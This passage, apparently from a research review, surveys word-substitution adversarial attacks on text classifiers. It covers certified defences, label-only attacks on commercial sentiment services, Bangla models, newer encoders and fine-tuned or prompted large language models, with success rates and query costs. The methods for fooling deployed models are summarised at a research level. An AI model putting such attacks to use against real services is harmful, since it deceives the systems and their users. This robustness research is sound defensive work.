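A proof covers only the substitutes on its list, and attackers can use others. Ye and colleagues reasoned that SAFER's accuracy under attack must be at least its certified 87.35%, which is true only for attacks that stay within SAFER's synonym sets. The growth bound paper reports 9.5% accuracy for SAFER on IMDB under TextFooler with its default settings, slightly below BERT with no defence. The two results are consistent because TextFooler's list of substitutes is longer.

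A longer list of allowed substitutions includes more false synonyms, which may change the correct label. In examples published by Jia and colleagues, "some of the worst writing" became "some of the toughest writing", and "incredible" became "unthinkable" in praise of how a film was made. A classifier that changed its label after such a swap would lose its certificate, even if a reader would also have changed the label. Generating alternatives with a language model does not necessarily help. *NLP Verification* (2024) describes an experiment in which many of the sentences from one such model were incoherent or contained invented content.

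The theorem in *CluCERT* limits how many words can change, but not which words can replace them. In a short phrase from a film review, one permitted change could turn "good" into "bad". A certificate for that phrase would guarantee that the model's label stays the same, which would make it wrong for the altered text.

In NLI, replacing "kid" with "girl" can likewise change the correct label, so a model guaranteed to keep its original prediction will be wrong on the new pair if it was right on the original. Jia and colleagues did not have people relabel the permitted versions of the SNLI pairs, so the 72.7% is a guarantee only that the predicted labels stay the same, and some of them may be wrong for the altered pairs.

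A model can also be certified because it relies on words that have no allowed substitutes. Jia and colleagues noticed this incentive on IMDB and deleted every word outside the vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors before passing the reviews to the model. This only partly solved the problem, since 24,389 of the 50,000 words in that vocabulary had no allowed substitutes either.

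## Tests on commercial services, other languages and larger models

Most of the experiments described so far used English text and classifiers the researchers fine-tuned themselves. A company's sentiment service may have different training data and hide its confidence scores. Researchers have also tested models for other languages, newer encoders and large language models, though often on fewer texts or with weaker checks.

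### Commercial sentiment services

Amazon, Google and other companies sell sentiment analysis services that return a label for a customer's text, sometimes with a score. *TextBugger* (2018) describes early tests on services from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Its attack mixes character edits with word swaps, so its results do not isolate the effect of synonyms.

Later tests used only word substitution and assumed that the attacker sees no scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that most real services hide these scores, but the Google, IBM and Microsoft services in the *TextBugger* tests returned a number for how positive or negative a text was.

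Label-only attacks cannot rank words by their effect on the classifier's confidence. Instead, they replace words with random synonyms until the label changes, which usually damages the text badly. They then repair as much of the text as they can while keeping the wrong label. When Liu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network on MR, the random stage changed 39% of the words and left the texts with an average similarity of 0.18 to the originals. Restoring original words and finding closer synonyms for the rest reduced the share of changed words to 11% and raised the similarity to 0.75.

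*TextHacker* (2022) adds a way to estimate from labels alone which words matter. If the attack replaces a substituted word again and the label stays wrong, that position probably matters little, so the attack lowers its weight. If the label becomes correct, the attack raises the weight. In tests on BERT with IMDB reviews, these weights cut the share of changed words from 6.2% to 3.4% but raised the success rate only from 79.6% to 81.5%.

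Hiding the scores therefore gives BERT limited protection. With at most 2,000 queries per review, the genetic attack succeeded on 50.9% of the same reviews and particle swarm on 60.3%, even though both use confidence scores. But both methods need many queries, and the comparison did not include TextFooler, which needs far fewer.

The table shows the label-only tests on commercial services.

| | Amazon | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
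|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | TextHacker | HQA-Attack | HQA-Attack |
| Texts | 20 IMDB reviews | 100 MR texts of at least 20 words | the same 100 |
| Query limit per text | 2,000 | 350 | 350 |
| Success rate | 75% | not reported | not reported |
| Words changed | 3.1% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Similarity to original | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The Amazon result of 15 out of 20 reviews (75%) is close to the 81.5% for BERT, but with so few reviews the margin of error is about 19 points either way. Two older label-only attacks each fooled the service on 13 reviews, and a difference of two reviews is too small to rank the methods.

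The figures for Google and Alibaba measure the quality of the altered texts, not how often those texts fooled the services. In a 20-word sentence, 7.1% is one or two words. The same attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1.0%, but it could make up to 1,000 queries there, and it never rejects a text for differing too much from the original.

Liu and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered texts from each of two datasets, MR and IMDB. The volunteers chose the correct label for 87.4% of the MR texts and 88.6% of the IMDB texts. These texts came from attacks on BERT, not on the commercial services. BERT seems clearly wrong in one published example. A reviewer complains that someone is "so enamored of her own creation" that she can't see how insufferable a character is. Replacing "enamored" with "enthralled" changed the label from negative to positive.

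A provider can replace the model behind a service without changing the product's name, so a successful attack in 2022 is weak evidence about the same service in 2026. Researchers ran these tests on texts from public datasets and did not record real attacks. The price of queries limited the Amazon test to 20 reviews. Liu and colleagues accept that someone trying to evade a real system may not need such careful substitutions, and they present their method mainly as a way to test and improve models. None of these tests involved a commercial NLI service.

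### Bangla classifiers

Most attacks rely on English resources such as WordNet and counter-fitted vectors. Bangla has more than 230 million speakers but much more limited resources of this kind. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) tested five models that classify Bangla text as positive, negative or neutral. Their four datasets contain 1,957 to 35,266 texts each, mostly from social media.

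The study tests TextFooler, BAE and three new attacks. One of the new attacks masks important words and uses XLM-RoBERTa, a model trained on 100 languages, to fill the gaps. The other two rewrite the whole sentence, either with a paraphrasing model or by translating it into English and back. To limit changes of meaning, the study requires a similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and altered text, as measured by LaBSE, a multilingual sentence encoder.

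The main results are for models already adversarially trained, which here meant adding altered texts to their training data. The table shows success rates averaged over the four datasets and three versions of this training.

| Model | Pre-training | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | Bangla | 37.4% | 58.6% |
| BanglishBERT | Bangla, including mixed-language text | 39.6% | 64.2% |
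| XLM-RoBERTa | 100 languages | 29.9% | 50.5% |
| MuRIL | Indian languages | 20.6% | 40.2% |
| IndicBERTv2 | Indian languages | 33.0% | 57.7% |

BAE was more successful than TextFooler against every model, though it was less successful in most of the English tests. One likely reason is that BAE's masked language model can generate words in any language it was trained on, while TextFooler needs a good source of synonyms. The similarity limit may also be looser than BAE's usual one.

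The BAE figures are harder to interpret because people in the English studies judged BAE's substitutes to be among the worst at preserving meaning, and Ahmed and colleagues did not ask people to check the Bangla texts. They warn that LaBSE can overestimate similarity for very short texts. In their own word-swap attack, replacing the word for "we" with a word for "one" in a sentence about harmless Bengalis changed the label from neutral to positive. The two words are not synonyms, but the swap gives no obvious reason for a positive label.

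The study's evidence on adversarial training is weaker than its summary suggests. Training on altered texts from all the attack families, rather than on paraphrases alone, slightly lowered the success rate of BAE, from 56.2% to 51.7%, and of TextFooler, from 33.5% to 30.9%. But the total benefit of adversarial training is unknown because Ahmed and colleagues had not yet finished the matching tests on models without it.

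Ahmed and colleagues attacked one undefended BanglaBERT model by swapping words. The attack succeeded on 30.5% of 190 texts from the dataset used to train the model and on 25.6% of 160 texts from another dataset. After adversarial training, the same attack had a 0.0% success rate against BanglaBERT. They attribute this result partly to the attack itself, which they describe as almost ineffective in Bangla.

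Pre-training mainly on Bangla did not make a model more robust. MuRIL resisted both attacks best, and Ahmed and colleagues suggest this is because it has a broader vocabulary of word pieces. They did not test this explanation. They also trained each model with only one random seed, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

### Newer encoders

DeBERTa and BGE-M3 are newer than BERT and RoBERTa. BGE-M3 was designed to turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, but it can also serve as the base of a classifier. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, the January 2025 benchmark, tests all four models against TextFooler on whole test sets instead of samples. SciTail is an NLI dataset with two labels, entailment and neutral. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for models without any defence.

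| Model | Weights | SST-2 | MR | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 91.5% to 6.6% | 85.6% to 3.9% | 92.8% to 44.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 124 million | 93.8% to 7.8% | 88.7% to 6.8% | 93.6% to 42.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 184 million | 95.2% to 8.6% | 90.7% to 9.9% | 95.5% to 47.0% |
| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 93.4% to 6.6% | 87.2% to 5.2% | 94.5% to 45.0% |

The newer encoders were more accurate than BERT on unaltered text, but at most six points more accurate under attack. BGE-M3 has five times as many weights as BERT but ended with the same accuracy on SST-2.

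Accuracy fell much less on SciTail than in the earlier attacks on SNLI, perhaps because of the labels more than the models. A word swap can easily break an entailment, but it will rarely make a hypothesis follow from a premise that did not already support it. Neutral pairs may therefore be hard to attack regardless of the encoder.

The strongest defence in the benchmark, a variant of TTSO that adjusts to the model's uncertainty, left DeBERTa with 56.1% accuracy on SST-2 and BERT with 43.3%. Like TTSO, it changes the model's confidence, so the same caution about hidden confidence scores applies.

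An attack can need to change more words to fool a newer encoder, a difference that success rates don't measure. Liu and colleagues' label-only attack changed 3.6% of the words in IMDB reviews for BERT but 10.0% for DeBERTa. On Yelp, the figures were 6.8% and 11.7%. A reader would be more likely to notice the heavier edits. On the single sentences of MR, the attack changed about 11% of the words for both models.

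Neither study tested ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT. Its newer design is not evidence that it resists synonym swaps better than BERT.

### Fine-tuned large language models

Developers can turn a large language model into a classifier by fine-tuning it on labelled examples, much as they would BERT, or by describing the task in a prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. Results for one kind of classifier may not apply to the other.

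In *TF-Attack*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many weights as BERT-base. It classified 97.0% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly. They then ran new searches against it on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They define the success rate as the fall in accuracy, which is close to the usual definition for a model this accurate.

| Dataset | TextFooler, success | TextFooler, words changed | BERT-Attack, success | BERT-Attack, words changed |
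|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 83.3% | 8.1% | 84.2% | 9.6% |
| Yelp | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.5% | 11.5% |
| MR | 81.3% | 10.5% | 82.8% | 10.2% |
| SNLI | 82.8% | 14.1% | 80.5% | 12.3% |
| MultiNLI | 77.1% | 11.5% | 75.8% | 8.4% |

LLaMA was only slightly harder to fool than BERT. In another part of the same study, BERT-Attack succeeded on 91.0% of IMDB reviews against BERT and 86.1% against LLaMA. The main difference was how long the attacks took. TextFooler averaged 32 seconds per review against BERT and about 17 minutes against LLaMA, because each query to the larger model takes much longer.

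TF-Attack, the method the paper introduces, has ChatGPT sort the words into five levels of importance. The attack can then replace all the words in a level at once instead of testing them one by one, which cut the time to about two minutes per review. The full version succeeded on 87.7% of IMDB reviews and 83.5% of SNLI pairs. However, it also adds typing errors and meaningless user names. In one example, "creation" became "crekation" and the sentence ended with "@kjdjq2". The TextFooler and BERT-Attack results are therefore better evidence about word substitution.

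Human labels suggest that many of the attacks on NLI remain valid. Crowdworkers agreed with the correct label on 77% of TextFooler's SNLI examples, compared with 85% of the unaltered pairs. If only that 77% counted as successes, TextFooler's success rate on SNLI would fall from 82.8% to about 64%. This is much more favourable to the attack than the relabelling by Zheng and Zhu, who confirmed errors by BERT on about a third of pairs. But Li, Chen and colleagues left out ratings where the workers differed widely, which probably removed some doubtful examples.

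Retraining on altered texts had mixed results, as it did for BERT. On IMDB, it cut the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 70.2% and slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered texts. On AG News, it cut the success rate by less than two percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 95.3% to 85.1%.

These results show that size alone did not protect one fine-tuned model from 2023. They do not measure the robustness of models that developers might fine-tune in 2026.

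### Prompted models and transferred examples

Many tests of large models reuse texts that fooled a smaller one. This takes little compute, but the attack that produced those texts searched for the smaller model's weaknesses, not the large one's. Li, Chen and colleagues used BERT-Attack on several models with IMDB reviews, then tried each set of altered reviews on the other models.

| Reviews altered to fool | Success on BERT | Success on LLaMA | Success on Baichuan | Success on ChatGPT |
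|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.0% | 8.7% | 19.6% | 12.6% |
| LLaMA | 16.6% | 86.1% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

Adversarial reviews made for BERT had a success rate of only 8.7% against LLaMA, but a new search against LLaMA itself raised it to 86.1%. The experiment did not include a new search against ChatGPT, so the 12.6% success rate there shows only how well BERT's adversarial examples transferred. Whether ChatGPT is far weaker against a direct search remains unknown.

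Reviews that the full TF-Attack method altered to fool BERT fooled ChatGPT about 35% of the time. That figure includes the effects of typing errors and other edits as well as synonym substitutions. ChatGPT had also ranked the words for the attack, which may have helped the examples transfer to it.

The January 2025 benchmark left out prompted models. In preliminary tests, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B were less accurate than the smaller encoders on unaltered text, and the developers thought poor accuracy there would make robustness figures misleading. That reason does not apply to every prompted model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched BERT on SST-2 in Valdes Gonzalez's cost comparison.

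*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) evaluates Flan-T5, a model trained to follow written instructions, against TextFooler and BERT-Attack on the SST-2 sentiment dataset. The version tested has 250 million weights, only about twice as many as BERT-base, so it is a poor guide to large models.

*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes attacks on much larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, in four classification tasks. A language model writes the altered texts, and the paper reports that they also fool models not involved in the attack. The method can do more than replace words with synonyms, so its successes may depend on other changes to the text. Both victim models are older than the leading models of 2026.

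None of these studies ran a new synonym search against a large prompted model on sentiment analysis or NLI. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least for short texts. Attacking 1,000 phrases would cost about $210 at the price Valdes Gonzalez gives for Claude on SST-2, assuming 350 queries per phrase, the limit in the Google and Alibaba tests.
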